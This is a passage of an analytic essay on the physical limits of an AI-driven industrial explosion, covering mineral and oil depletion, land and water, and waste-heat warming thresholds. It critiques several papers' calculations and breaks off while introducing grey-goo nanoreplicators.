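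Growth forecasts remain far apart. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in each group was annual GDP growth of 2.5 per cent. Even if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expected growth of only about 4 per cent, which would double the economy in about 18 years. They disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve, so another impressive demonstration of AI's abilities would do little to settle the question.

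Figures for physical production would be more informative. If Binder is right, once AI can do most jobs, orders for machine tools and metals should rise within months, their prices should jump, and factories should at first hire more people. Electricity output would rise later, over several years. If weak links limit growth instead, AI should keep improving while physical output grows by a few per cent a year, and pay should rise for the work that machines can't do. An increase in the number of robots would mean little unless robots also replaced people in mines, power stations and chip factories.

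Some of these signs could take a long time to appear. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, economies that eventually explode look the same for 75 years as those that eventually stall. Their faster scenario is easier to test, because growth would pass 6 per cent by 2030.

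## How soon would minerals, oil and land run short?

If automated industry doubled every year or two, step 3 would depend on how much of each material the Earth holds and how long it would last.

### How long a stock lasts when use keeps growing

Let D be the amount of a material that people now use each year, R the amount left, and r the continuous growth rate of use. After t years, yearly use is De^(rt), and total use since the start is

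(D/r)(e^(rt) − 1)

The material runs out when this total reaches R. Solving for t gives the depletion time:

t = (1/r) ln(1 + rR/D)

*Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (Bartlett, 1978) derives the same formula and calls the result the exponential expiration time. R/D is the number of years the stock would last if use stayed at its current rate.

| Stock | Constant use | Use grows 3 per cent a year | Use doubles every year |
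|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years of present use | 1,000 years | 114 years | 9.4 years |
| A million years of present use | 1,000,000 years | 344 years | 19.4 years |
| Copper reserves (980 million tonnes) | 43 years | 27 years | 4.9 years |
| All known and expected copper deposits (5 billion tonnes) | 217 years | 67 years | 7.2 years |

If use doubles every year, a stock a thousand times larger lasts only ten years longer, because ten doublings multiply yearly use by about a thousand. Flanagan (2026) reports in *Copper*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary, that mines produced about 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025, that known deposits hold 1.5 billion tonnes, and that geologists expect another 3.5 billion in undiscovered deposits.

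Bartlett explains that the formula behind these dates describes use that grows at a constant rate until the last tonne and then drops to zero. In practice, as the best ore runs out, prices rise, buyers economise and miners turn to poorer rock. The depletion time is the longest a given stock could support that rate of growth, and growth would probably slow before then.

### Reserves and resources

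The size of the stock is also uncertain. USGS (2026) defines a resource as a concentration of material that is, or might become, profitable to extract, and reserves as the part that would be profitable to extract today. Mining companies look for only as much ore as their business needs, so reserves are more like a warehouse inventory than a measure of what the Earth holds.

The world's copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have since produced about 712 million tonnes, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million. Estimated total copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, also rose, from 1.6 billion tonnes in 1970 to about 5 billion. Someone who put the 1970 reserves into the depletion formula would have expected copper to run out decades ago.

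But prospectors had more than 50 years to make those discoveries. If copper use doubled every year, they would have about five years to replace today's reserves.

Lithium shows how quickly mining can expand when demand is strong. USGS puts production outside the United States at 6,100 tons in 1994 and world production at 290,000 tons in 2025, so output doubled about every five and a half years. An economy that doubled every 14 months would need its mines to expand almost five times as fast. Robots could speed up the digging, but a new mine also needs exploration, permits, roads and power.

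### Poorer ore and the mineralogical barrier

Around 1900, copper miners worked rock that contained about 2 per cent copper. The average is now about 0.5 per cent, so miners process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. The average can also fall because better machinery makes poorer rock worth mining, so the decline doesn't prove that copper is scarce. With the same technology, though, copper costs more to extract from poorer rock.

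In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that the equipment needed to mine a tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the ore's grade, because halving the grade means processing twice the rock. Smelting gets no harder, because mills first concentrate copper ore to a standard grade of about 30 per cent. A comparison of 34 metals implies a smaller effect than Binder assumes, with halving the grade raising energy use across the whole supply chain by about half. Another study found a larger effect for mining and milling alone, because mills have to grind poorer ore more finely.

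The rule may fail altogether at very low grades. In ordinary ore, copper forms separate mineral grains, which mills can separate from the crushed rock by flotation. In common rock, individual copper atoms replace other atoms inside silicate crystals, and extracting them means destroying the crystals chemically. The geologist Brian Skinner argued that relatively little copper occurs at grades between those of ore and common rock. The boundary, called the mineralogical barrier, probably lies near a grade of 0.1 per cent for copper. Binder cites an estimate that the energy needed for extraction jumps there by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

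Making a kilogram of copper today takes about 37 megajoules, according to Binder. If extracting it from ordinary rock took 100 to 1,000 times as much, producing this year's copper supply would need a continuous 3 to 27 terawatts, compared with the roughly 18 terawatts the whole world now uses for everything. Copper would still exist beyond the barrier, but extracting it would compete with most other uses of energy.

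The barrier matters for many metals that are rare in the crust. Skinner (1979), in *Earth resources*, expected that continued supplies of tin, tungsten, silver, lead and zinc would require recovering them from common rock. Iron, aluminium, silicon, magnesium, titanium and manganese are abundant enough to have no such barrier.

Both the size of the jump and its existence are uncertain. *Modelling the Skinner Thesis* (Auping, 2014) reports that Skinner estimated production costs would rise roughly tenfold at the same grade. It also reports that a 2008 analysis of copper mining could not establish whether copper grades have two peaks, as Skinner proposed, or one. In Auping's simulations, copper grades unexpectedly fell more slowly with two peaks than with one, so a barrier would not necessarily bring an earlier shortage.

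### Binder's estimates, metal by metal

Binder estimated how much more mining equipment each tonne of metal would require if the economy were 2, 5 or 10 times its present size. In the table, 1.0 means no change from today.

| Metal | Reserves, in years of present use | 2 times today's economy | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 85 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Lithium | 125 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
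| Iron | 76 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 64 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 43 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 35 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Cobalt | 38 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Rare earths (dysprosium) | over 230 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Platinum group (iridium) | 100 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Reserve life is a poor guide to scarcity. Rare earths have the longest reserve life in the table but one of the steepest increases in cost, because dysprosium, which lets magnets work at high temperatures, makes up only a small part of the ore. Miners might have to dig up and process 50 to 100 times as much other material to get it. Lithium's figure of 125 years is already out of date, since the same reserves would last about 103 years at the 2025 rate of production.

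Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so an economy ten times today's size is not an extravagant case.

At that size, the copper estimate looks too low. Binder assumes that nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, and that a larger economy needs proportionally more. An economy ten times today's size would need 8 billion tonnes, so miners would have to produce another 7.2 billion. The USGS figures suggest that only about 5 billion remain in known and expected deposits, enough for an economy about seven times today's size. Binder says his extrapolation probably breaks down at ten times, but without substitutes for copper it would break down sooner.

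#### Why expensive metals barely slow growth

If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment per tonne, Binder's round-the-clock growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year, and if they needed 20 times as much, it would fall to 0.75. Binder explains that mining is about 1 per cent of output, so even a large increase in its cost adds little to the cost of a factory.

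This would no longer hold if miners had to cross the mineralogical barrier. By extrapolation from Binder's results, a hundredfold rise in equipment for the same mines would cut the growth rate by about a fifth, and a thousandfold rise would cut it much further. Manufacturers would have strong reasons to stop using copper before then.

Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. It conducts 61 per cent as well for the same thickness but has a third of the density, so an aluminium wire that carries the same current is thicker but weighs about half as much. Most overhead power lines already use it. Aluminium motors and transformers are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones, which most factories could accept. Flanagan lists aluminium as a substitute for copper in power cables, electrical equipment and radiators, plastic as a substitute in water pipes, and optical fibre as one in telecommunications.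 Electricity limits aluminium production, since smelting a tonne takes about 15 megawatt-hours.

Some substitutes are much worse than the materials they replace. Ferrite magnets, which need no rare earths, store about a tenth as much magnetic energy as the best rare-earth magnets, so motors that use them are usually larger or weaker.

Gold and silver are a harder case. A commenter on Binder's work calculated that producing today's quantities from common rock would cost more than the entire economy, and pointed out that electronics need gold. The calculation is plausible for gold, because ordinary rock holds only a few milligrams per tonne and a year's supply would require processing close to a trillion tonnes. But electronics use less than a tenth of the gold that mines produce, and most of the gold ever mined is in jewellery and vaults, where industry could buy it. Silver is a greater concern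 because industry uses more than half the supply. Binder's table omits both metals, which is a real gap, although high prices would encourage manufacturers to use less.

#### Why recycling helps more after growth slows

Recycling cannot supply much of the metal for a fast-growing economy. If equipment lasts L years, today's scrap comes from equipment built L years ago, when industry was smaller. If industry grows at a continuous rate r, even perfect recycling can supply only a fraction e^(−rL) of the metal it needs. That fraction is about 41 per cent at 3 per cent growth with 30-year equipment, and about 3 per cent if industry doubles every year and equipment lasts five years.

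In the United States, scrap supplies about 30 per cent of copper, according to Flanagan, but more than four-fifths of that scrap is factory offcuts. Recycling could sustain a very large economy after growth stopped, but nearly all the additional metal needed during growth would have to come from mines.

#### Shortages before depletion

A shortage can also arise while plenty of material remains in the ground. According to the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), a mine in Spruce Pine, North Carolina, is the only known source of large quantities of the very pure quartz used to make crucibles for silicon production. Hurricane Helene flooded the town in 2024 and briefly threatened global chip supplies. China has since put export controls on rare earths.

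Prices can mislead for the same reason. The podcast links near-record copper prices in 2026 to data-centre construction, limited water and declining ore grades. But American copper prices had already reached a record average in 2025, and Flanagan reports that analysts attributed the rise mainly to uncertainty about tariffs. Disruptions like these could delay an industrial explosion for months or years, but they are little evidence of when the Earth's copper would run out.

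### Oil and other fossil fuels

Metals accumulate in buildings and machines, but people burn most of the oil they extract. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that roughly a third of past use, about 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and equipment that exist today.

Doubling the economy with present methods would take another 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, including fuel for transport. By then the world would have used 70 to 80 per cent of its recoverable oil. A fourfold expansion would largely exhaust it, and a fivefold one would require 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, more than the remaining supply. If output doubled every 14 months, it would quadruple in 28 months.

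Natural gas would last longer. People have used only about 16 per cent of it, and geological limits would become serious once the economy grew to around eight to ten times its present size. Coal could support far more growth, but burning that much would do catastrophic damage to the climate.

Oil is the resource most likely to run short in the way the exhaustion argument describes, but industry can replace it. A commenter noted that companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas, and Binder agreed that his limit applies only to present production methods. Industry could also run mostly on electricity, which in his calculations lengthens the doubling time to about a year and a half, not counting construction delays. Oil depletion would therefore change how the economy grows and slow its growth, but probably not stop it.

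Oil costs affect growth much more than metal costs do. If oil and gas extraction needed ten times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.41. An economy that switched to electricity before oil became that expensive would grow faster than one that did not.

### Materials for solar power

Binder also calculated how much material his fast-copying solar power system would need as it expanded, shown below in millions of tonnes. If panels covered all the Earth's land, the system would deliver 6,000 terawatts.

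| Element | 18 TW (today's energy use) | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW (all land) | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 or less | no figure |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | no figure |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
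| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | at least 2,000 |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |
| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21 | 125 | 240 | 1,900 |
| Carbon | 67 | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | at least 7,500,000 |

Caesium and iodine reserves would run out before the system reached 100 terawatts, fewer than three doublings from today's energy use. Neither shortage looks decisive, since seawater contains plenty of iodine and Binder expects panels could work without caesium. Tin reserves would run out at around 500 terawatts.

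Binder concludes that copper would become a limit only after panels covered most of the land. An early instalment of his work puts identified copper resources at 2.1 billion tonnes, but the table gives 1.5 billion. According to Flanagan's summary, the larger figure includes 600 million tonnes that miners had already extracted. The smaller figure is therefore the right measure of what is left in known deposits.

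On that measure, the solar power system would use up all identified copper at about 1,700 terawatts, when panels would cover a little over a quarter of the land. Binder's conclusion holds only if miners find most of the 3.5 billion tonnes of copper that geologists expect but have not located. Nickel could run short earlier, at about 1,350 terawatts. But the table's figure for nickel is a minimum, and nodules on the floor of one region of the Pacific hold an estimated 270 million tonnes more. Nobody had mined such nodules commercially by 2025.

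The table also leaves out the machines that would use the electricity, and it counts each component only once, although Binder designed the system to last one year. If its owners recycled 95 per cent of the copper each year, replacing the rest in a system covering all land would take about 260 million tonnes a year, 11 times what mines produce now. A power system on that scale would need almost perfect recycling, longer-lasting parts or much less copper.

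### Land, water and food

Land could become scarce before most metals do. Binder's panels would average about 40 watts per square metre in a sunny place, so supplying today's energy use would take about 450,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Sweden. After four doublings of energy use, the panels would cover an area somewhat smaller than the Sahara. A fifth doubling would require about 14 million square kilometres, nearly as much as all the world's cropland. Just over three more doublings would cover the remaining land.

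Solar developers would have good reason to start in deserts, where land is sunny and cheap. Panels could also float on the sea, at a higher cost. But if suitable empty land became scarce, farmers would struggle to compete with solar developers for land. A sunny hectare of panels could produce about 3.5 million kilowatt-hours a year. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, that would bring in $35,000 before costs, while a hectare of wheat at average yields brings in less than $1,000.

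Mines also need land, and they need much more of it as ore grades fall. If copper output rose tenfold and the average grade fell to 0.15 per cent, miners would process about 150 billion tonnes of rock a year, over 30 times as much as now. Most of the rock would end up as waste near mining communities, and some of that waste would be toxic.

Fresh water is likely to run short locally first. Mines, chip factories and many data centres use it, often in dry regions, while farming takes about 70 per cent of the fresh water people withdraw worldwide. A river supplies a limited amount of water each year, so a new factory upstream may leave less for a farm below.

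Desalination can relieve a water shortage where somebody pays for the energy. Some copper mines in Chile's Atacama Desert already pump desalinated seawater thousands of metres uphill. People withdraw about 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year. Producing that much by desalination would take about 1.6 terawatts, less than a tenth of today's energy use, plus the energy to move it inland. A large machine economy could afford this, but poor farmers would need someone else to pay.

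Eight billion people get less than one terawatt of energy from their food. Companies already grow edible microbes using hydrogen made with electricity, though in tiny quantities. Even if a large-scale version of this process wasted nine-tenths of the electricity, feeding everyone would take less than 1 per cent of the output of a 1,000-terawatt economy. Such an economy would be physically able to feed everyone, so any hunger would result from who owned the machines and land.

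For the first few doublings, shortages of materials would mostly redirect growth, from copper to aluminium and from oil to electricity, and slow it somewhat. They would stop it only if a material had no workable substitute. Land is a firmer limit for a solar-powered economy, which could grow from today's energy use to covering all land with solar panels in just over eight doublings, or between 8 and 17 years if each doubling took one to two years. People could lose farmland and water well before then, while most of the Earth's iron and aluminium was still in the ground.

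## Would energy supply or waste heat set the limit on Earth?

Machines need energy as well as metal and land, and nearly all the energy they use ends up as heat. Growth could stop because energy ran short or because the planet became too hot. The difference matters for step 5 because people can survive without cheap copper but not in extreme heat.

### Five limits on energy use

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how long energy use could grow at a constant rate before it met each of five limits. They start from present world use of 633 exajoules a year, which is a continuous 20 terawatts. For a limit on yearly use, the time is

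t = k/r, where k = ln(limit ÷ present use)

and r is the continuous growth rate. Fuel is a stock, so for that limit they use the depletion-time formula, which gives a k that rises slightly with the growth rate.

The five limits are:

- Fuel stocks run out. Almost all the fuel in this calculation is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen in seawater that could power fusion reactors. It holds more than 20 million times as much energy as the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium.
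- Waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100 °C, the boiling point of water. Nachtrieb and Smith call this the Kelvin limit.
- Energy use equals all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 8,600 times present use.
- Energy use equals the Sun's whole output, which people could collect only by surrounding the Sun with solar panels.
- Further growth requires a civilisation to reach new stars faster than light. At 15 per cent growth, this happens when its boundary is 20 light years away.

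The table gives the coefficients and the resulting times in years. The last column applies the same formulas to energy use that doubles every year, as it might in a fast industrial explosion.

| Limit | k, from 1 to 15 per cent growth | 1 per cent | 3 per cent | 15 per cent | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight on Earth | 9.1 | 910 | 300 | 60 | 13 |
| Surface boils | 10.0 | 1,000 | 330 | 67 | 14 |
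| Fuel stocks | 19.3 to 22.0 | 1,930 | 680 | 147 | 34 |
| The Sun's output | 30.6 | 3,060 | 1,020 | 204 | 44 |
| Speed of light | 43.6 to 35.5 | 4,360 | 1,340 | 237 | 45 |

If fusion worked on a large enough scale, waste heat would boil the oceans long before their deuterium ran out. But nobody has built a commercial fusion power station. Without fusion, Nachtrieb and Smith's figures for coal, oil, gas and uranium come to about 1,000 years of present energy use. That stock would last 34 years at 15 per cent growth and between nine and ten years if use doubled every year. Reactors that used nearly all the energy in uranium, instead of less than 1 per cent of it, could roughly double the total, which would allow energy use to double about once more.

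The sunlight limit is also generous, because it assumes that people capture all the sunlight that reaches the planet and waste none of it. Binder's panels would deliver 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the land, about one twenty-ninth of that limit. Energy use that grew by 15 per cent a year would reach 6,000 terawatts in 38 years.

Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, and the paper calls solar collection in space "the obvious next step" if AI's energy demand keeps growing. A month before the paper's date, Blue Origin applied to the FCC, the US communications regulator, for permission to launch up to 51,600 satellites that would work as a data centre. The paper mentions a similar application by SpaceX but not this one. Smith's affiliation is a reason to look closely at the choice of growth rate, though not to reject the arithmetic, which anyone can check.

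### Whose energy use grows by 15 per cent?

The 67-year figure comes from applying the growth rate of a very small industry to the whole world's energy use. Nachtrieb and Smith took the 15 per cent from the recent growth of what they call AI electricity use, which they put at only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. Even that share appears to cover all data centres, including those that stream films and store email. The blogger dshr (2026), in *The Kelvin Limit*, took the calculation's starting figure to be data-centre demand alone, but it is the energy used worldwide for all purposes.

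Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report by the International Energy Agency. That is about 1.75 exajoules, or less than 0.3 per cent of world energy use. If it grew by 15 per cent a year, it would take 39 years just to equal the energy that the world uses now:

ln(633 ÷ 1.75) ÷ 0.15 ≈ 39

The 67 years would begin only then, so waste heat would bring the surface to boiling after about 106 years. If all other energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, that date would hardly change.

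Nachtrieb and Smith also project that AI will use as much as the rest of the world combined by about 2050. At the growth rates in their simulation, 15 per cent for AI and 2 per cent for everything else, this would happen in about 2056 if they mean electricity and about 2070 if they mean all energy. The simulation is more realistic than the table because it treats AI separately. Solar panels cover the land by about 2100 in the simulation, and the deuterium lasts until 2200. However, the simulation leaves out climate, and by 2200 the surface would have been above boiling point for decades.

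Growth of 15 per cent a year is reasonable for data centres' electricity use in the next few years. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected about that rate from 2024 to 2030. Actual growth in 2025 was 17 per cent, and 50 per cent for data centres that specialise in AI. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that world electricity demand grew by 3 per cent that year. The agency estimates that any extra economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. If all energy use grew by 15 per cent a year from 2025, it would more than quadruple by 2035.

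So data centres alone are unlikely to overheat the planet within a lifetime. But in an industrial explosion, steelworks, mines and chip factories would multiply as well. At the speeds Binder calculates, total energy use could grow much faster than 15 per cent a year.

### How waste heat warms the planet

The Earth's temperature is steady when the planet radiates as much energy as it receives. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write this balance as

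S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts per square metre. Dividing S by four averages it over the whole globe, including the night side. A is the albedo, the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, which is about 0.3. Q is waste heat, T is the surface temperature in kelvin, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and τ allows for the heat that greenhouse gases trap.

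The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. World energy use, spread over the same area, comes to 0.04 watts. According to the equation, this warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases that people have added have a warming effect of 2.7 watts, nearly 70 times that of energy use.

Waste heat would warm the Earth as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, about 3.7 watts per square metre, if energy use grew to 94 times its present level. That would take about 30 years at 15 per cent growth a year, and less than seven if energy use doubled every year.

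The simple equation gives only 1.1 °C of warming for those 3.7 watts, whereas climate scientists expect doubled carbon dioxide to warm the surface by about 3 °C in the long run. Much of the difference comes from water vapour, a greenhouse gas. Warmer air holds more of it, but the equation keeps the atmosphere fixed. Balbi and Lingam accept that their method probably underestimates warming. For a forecast of 1.2 watts of waste heat per square metre over the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gave 0.36 °C, while detailed climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

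Balbi and Lingam use two danger points. Rapid warming of about 6 °C might cause ecosystems to collapse worldwide, because species depend on one another. At a temperature of around 57 °C, the planet could begin to lose its water to space. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, use results from fuller climate models, in which a runaway greenhouse effect begins once sunlight becomes 10 to 21 per cent stronger. In this effect, warming causes more warming until the surface is far too hot for life. Abbot and Malani assume that waste heat has the same effect as extra sunlight.

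| Threshold | Extra heat, watts per square metre | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 15 per cent growth | Yearly doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming effect of doubled carbon dioxide | 3.7 | 94 | 30 | 6.6 |
| 6 °C of warming, simple equation | 20 | 520 | 42 | 9.0 |
| Runaway greenhouse, climate models | 24 to 50 | 600 to 1,300 | 43 to 48 | 9.2 to 10.3 |
| Surface at 57 °C, simple equation | 170 | 4,400 | 56 | 12.1 |
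| Surface at 100 °C, Nachtrieb and Smith | 850 | 22,000 | 67 | 14.4 |

The climate models suggest that a runaway could begin with only slightly more heat than the simple equation needs for 6 °C of warming. With the stronger warming that scientists expect from carbon dioxide, 6 °C would take only about twice the heat in the first row, which is one more doubling.

Boiling is a poor choice of limit because people would be in serious trouble six or seven doublings earlier. Nachtrieb and Smith's calculation is also slightly off, because a coefficient of 10.0 implies that the surface starts at about −18 °C, its temperature without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual average of 15 °C gives 62 years instead of 67.

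### Waste heat at ordinary rates of growth

In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Tom Murphy makes a similar calculation that does not involve AI. He supposes that energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold each century, which is close to its historical rate. At that rate, Earth's surface would reach boiling point in just over 400 years. Murphy says this is not a forecast. He expects energy use to stop growing much sooner, and uses the absurd result to show that growth must end.

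Murphy then argues that the economy cannot keep growing for long after energy use stops growing. If it did, physical goods would shrink to a tiny share of spending, and food and energy would become almost free. But everyone needs food and energy, and their supply is limited, so one rich buyer could buy it all and raise the price. *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025) reaches a less absolute conclusion. In its economic model, which includes damage from heat, long-run growth continues only if people do something about the heat.

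Abbot and Malani reply to Murphy that a runaway greenhouse would begin before the oceans boiled, which shortens his 400 years to about 300. But they also argue that energy use need not keep growing at 2.3 per cent a year. Between 1965 and 2020, world population grew by 1.54 per cent a year, income per person by 1.73 per cent and output per unit of energy by 1.2 per cent, so energy use grew by about 2.07 per cent a year. If population stopped growing and the other trends continued, energy use would grow by only 0.53 per cent a year, and the heat limit would be more than a thousand years away. If income also grew slightly more slowly, energy use might never reach that limit.

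This is a good answer to Murphy, but it applies poorly to self-copying machines. Falling human birth rates would not slow the growth of a robot population, and an efficiency gain of 1.2 per cent a year is far too small to offset an economy that doubles every year or two. Even a tenfold improvement in efficiency would allow only 3.3 more doublings. Growth has already outpaced efficiency in data centres, whose electricity use has kept rising even though the IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year.

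### The claim that 6.5 years remain

Zhu and Zhu (2026) give a much more urgent warning in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*. They write that heat from human activity will breach critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years, and propose AI's heat as a new "planetary boundary", a limit beyond which the Earth's natural systems may become unstable.

The calculation has two steps. Zhu and Zhu put the planet 0.3 °C below 1.5 °C of warming, and multiply this by an estimate of how much heat warms the surface by one degree. The result is a remaining allowance of 1.42 × 10²³ joules. They then divide by the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy that the Earth absorbs and the energy it radiates. This is now about 1.36 watts per square metre, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year:

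1.42 × 10²³ ÷ 2.19 × 10²² ≈ 6.5 years

This sum assumes a constant imbalance and does not include AI or its growth. Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat "currently a minor factor". Nearly all of the imbalance is heat from sunlight that greenhouse gases have kept in, although Zhu and Zhu describe it as waste heat that the Earth has failed to radiate. If all the energy that people use each year turned into heat, it would equal only 3 per cent of the imbalance, and data centres' electricity equals less than a hundredth of 1 per cent. Murphy's figure of about a tenth for all human energy use is too high because he divides the waste heat by the area of the Earth's disc but the imbalance by the area of its whole surface, which is four times as large.

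If data centres' electricity use grew by 50 per cent every year, as it did in 2025 for AI-focused ones, their heat would shorten the 6.5 years by a day or two. Zhu and Zhu also describe a runaway case in which AI's heat uses up the allowance in four to five years. That would require AI to release, on average over those years, 10 to 21 times as much energy as the whole world now uses.

The treatment of the imbalance also has problems. Surface temperature doesn't rise in step with the total heat the planet gains. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026), about 91 per cent of the extra energy goes into the oceans and just 1 per cent warms the surface and lower air. The imbalance also wouldn't stay constant if greenhouse gases stopped increasing, because a warmer surface radiates more heat and the imbalance shrinks as the planet warms. A diagram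 by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, illustrates this for doubled carbon dioxide.

The sum implies warming of 0.46 °C a decade. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) estimates the actual human-caused rate at 0.27 °C a decade and attributes it to record greenhouse gas emissions and a fall in sunlight-reflecting air pollution. It also puts warming at 1.37 °C in 2025, so the remaining gap is less than half of what Zhu and Zhu assume. According to Earth System Science Data, the journal that published the study, the world is expected to pass 1.5 °C in about four years.

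The world may therefore cross this threshold even sooner than Zhu and Zhu say, but because of greenhouse gases rather than waste heat. Governments chose 1.5 °C as a target for limiting damage, not because the whole ecosystem is known to collapse at that point. The risks rise with every further fraction of a degree. AI could contribute more to warming through the gas and coal burned to power it than through the heat of its chips.

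### Solar panels, fusion and the order of the limits

The amount of heat an industrial explosion added would depend on its energy source. All the energy released by fission, fusion and fossil fuels becomes extra heat, because it would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. A nuclear power station typically releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, including the heat the electricity itself becomes. Power beamed from space would also add heat, because collectors in orbit would catch sunlight that would otherwise miss the Earth.

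Most of the sunlight that solar panels on the ground absorb would have warmed the soil anyway. The panels turn part of it into electricity before it becomes heat. For this reason, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026, part 1) calls solar and wind power thermodynamically safe.

That is nearly right, but panels are often darker than the ground they cover, so less sunlight escapes back to space. Balbi and Lingam express the extra heat as

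Q = P(A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ)

where P is the power collected, A is the reflectivity without panels and Aₛ is the reflectivity of the panels. For perfectly black panels and the Earth's average reflectivity of 0.3, the extra heat is 0.3 units for each unit of power, less than a third of what fusion would add.

This formula assumes that panels turn all the sunlight they absorb into useful power, but real panels convert only about a fifth. If desert sand reflects 35 per cent of sunlight and a panel reflects 10 per cent, the panel absorbs an extra 25 units out of every 100 and produces about 20 units of electricity. The extra heat is then 1.25 units per unit of electricity, which is still less than half the nuclear figure but no better than power beamed from space to an efficient receiver. Panels over dark forest or open sea, which reflect about as little sunlight as the panels do, would add almost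 no extra heat, but solar power is cheapest in deserts.

At a very large scale, even solar power would warm the planet. If panels covered all the land and absorbed an extra tenth of the sunlight that reached them, they would add about 5 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the globe. That is more than a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide would add. Nuclear power stations producing the same 6,000 terawatts of electricity as the panels would add about 35 watts per square metre, enough to start a runaway greenhouse effect in some climate models.

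The first limit therefore depends on the fuel. Carbon dioxide from coal and gas would do severe damage long before their heat mattered. A fusion economy would reach the heat limit after about seven doublings, with almost all its deuterium unused. A solar economy would face serious land and heat constraints at about the same time, after roughly eight doublings. At one to two years per doubling, the fusion and solar limits would arrive 7 to 17 years after rapid growth began, before most metals would run out.

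The oceans would delay the warming, which could make the danger easier to ignore. If fusion power doubled every year, then by the time its waste heat matched the heating from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, the total heat released would equal only what Earth now gains in about four years from its energy imbalance. Most of the warming would still be to come, and each further year of growth would double the rate of heating. However, engineers could calculate this warming in advance far more reliably than geologists can estimate undiscovered copper.

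People might also offset the heat by reflecting sunlight. Offsetting 3.7 watts per square metre would require reflecting about 1.6 per cent of the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs. After the heat had doubled three more times, it would require 12 per cent, which would leave less light for crops and solar panels. Abbot and Malani point out that even blocking the Sun entirely would postpone the limit only slightly. Nothing would grow outdoors, and the heat could double only about six times from the 3.7-watt level before reaching the limit again.

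## Could microscopic replicators consume the living world?

Waste heat is also the main obstacle in the oldest version of the claim, in which microscopic machines use living things as raw material. In 1986, Drexler warned of omnivorous artificial "bacteria" and of artificial "plants". With leaves no more efficient than solar cells, these plants could crowd out real ones and leave animals with foliage they couldn't eat. Drexler called the threat from such replicators the grey goo problem, although they need not be grey or gooey. He chose the name to stress that a machine could outbreed living things without being better than them in any way people value. He feared that a single laboratory accident could start the process.

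*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) explains why living matter would suit such machines better than rock. Most designs for nanorobots need a lot of carbon, which makes up about 23 per cent of living matter by weight but only 0.03 per cent of the Earth's crust. Living matter is also a fuel. Burning a kilogram of wood releases about 19 megajoules, whereas most rock has already reacted with oxygen and can release little more energy. The natural radioactivity of rock is at least a hundred billion times too weak to run a nanorobot. The danger is therefore to the thin layer of life on the Earth's surface, which Freitas estimates at about 5 trillion tonnes.

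### Two hours, if nothing gets in the way

Freitas estimates that the simplest replicator able to digest every kind of living matter would contain about 70 million atoms and weigh about as much as the smallest free-living cells. If each of its two arms placed a million atoms a second, assembly alone would take 35 seconds. Freitas allows 100 seconds for a complete copy. The total mass of replicators after t seconds is then

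M = M₀e^(t/τ)

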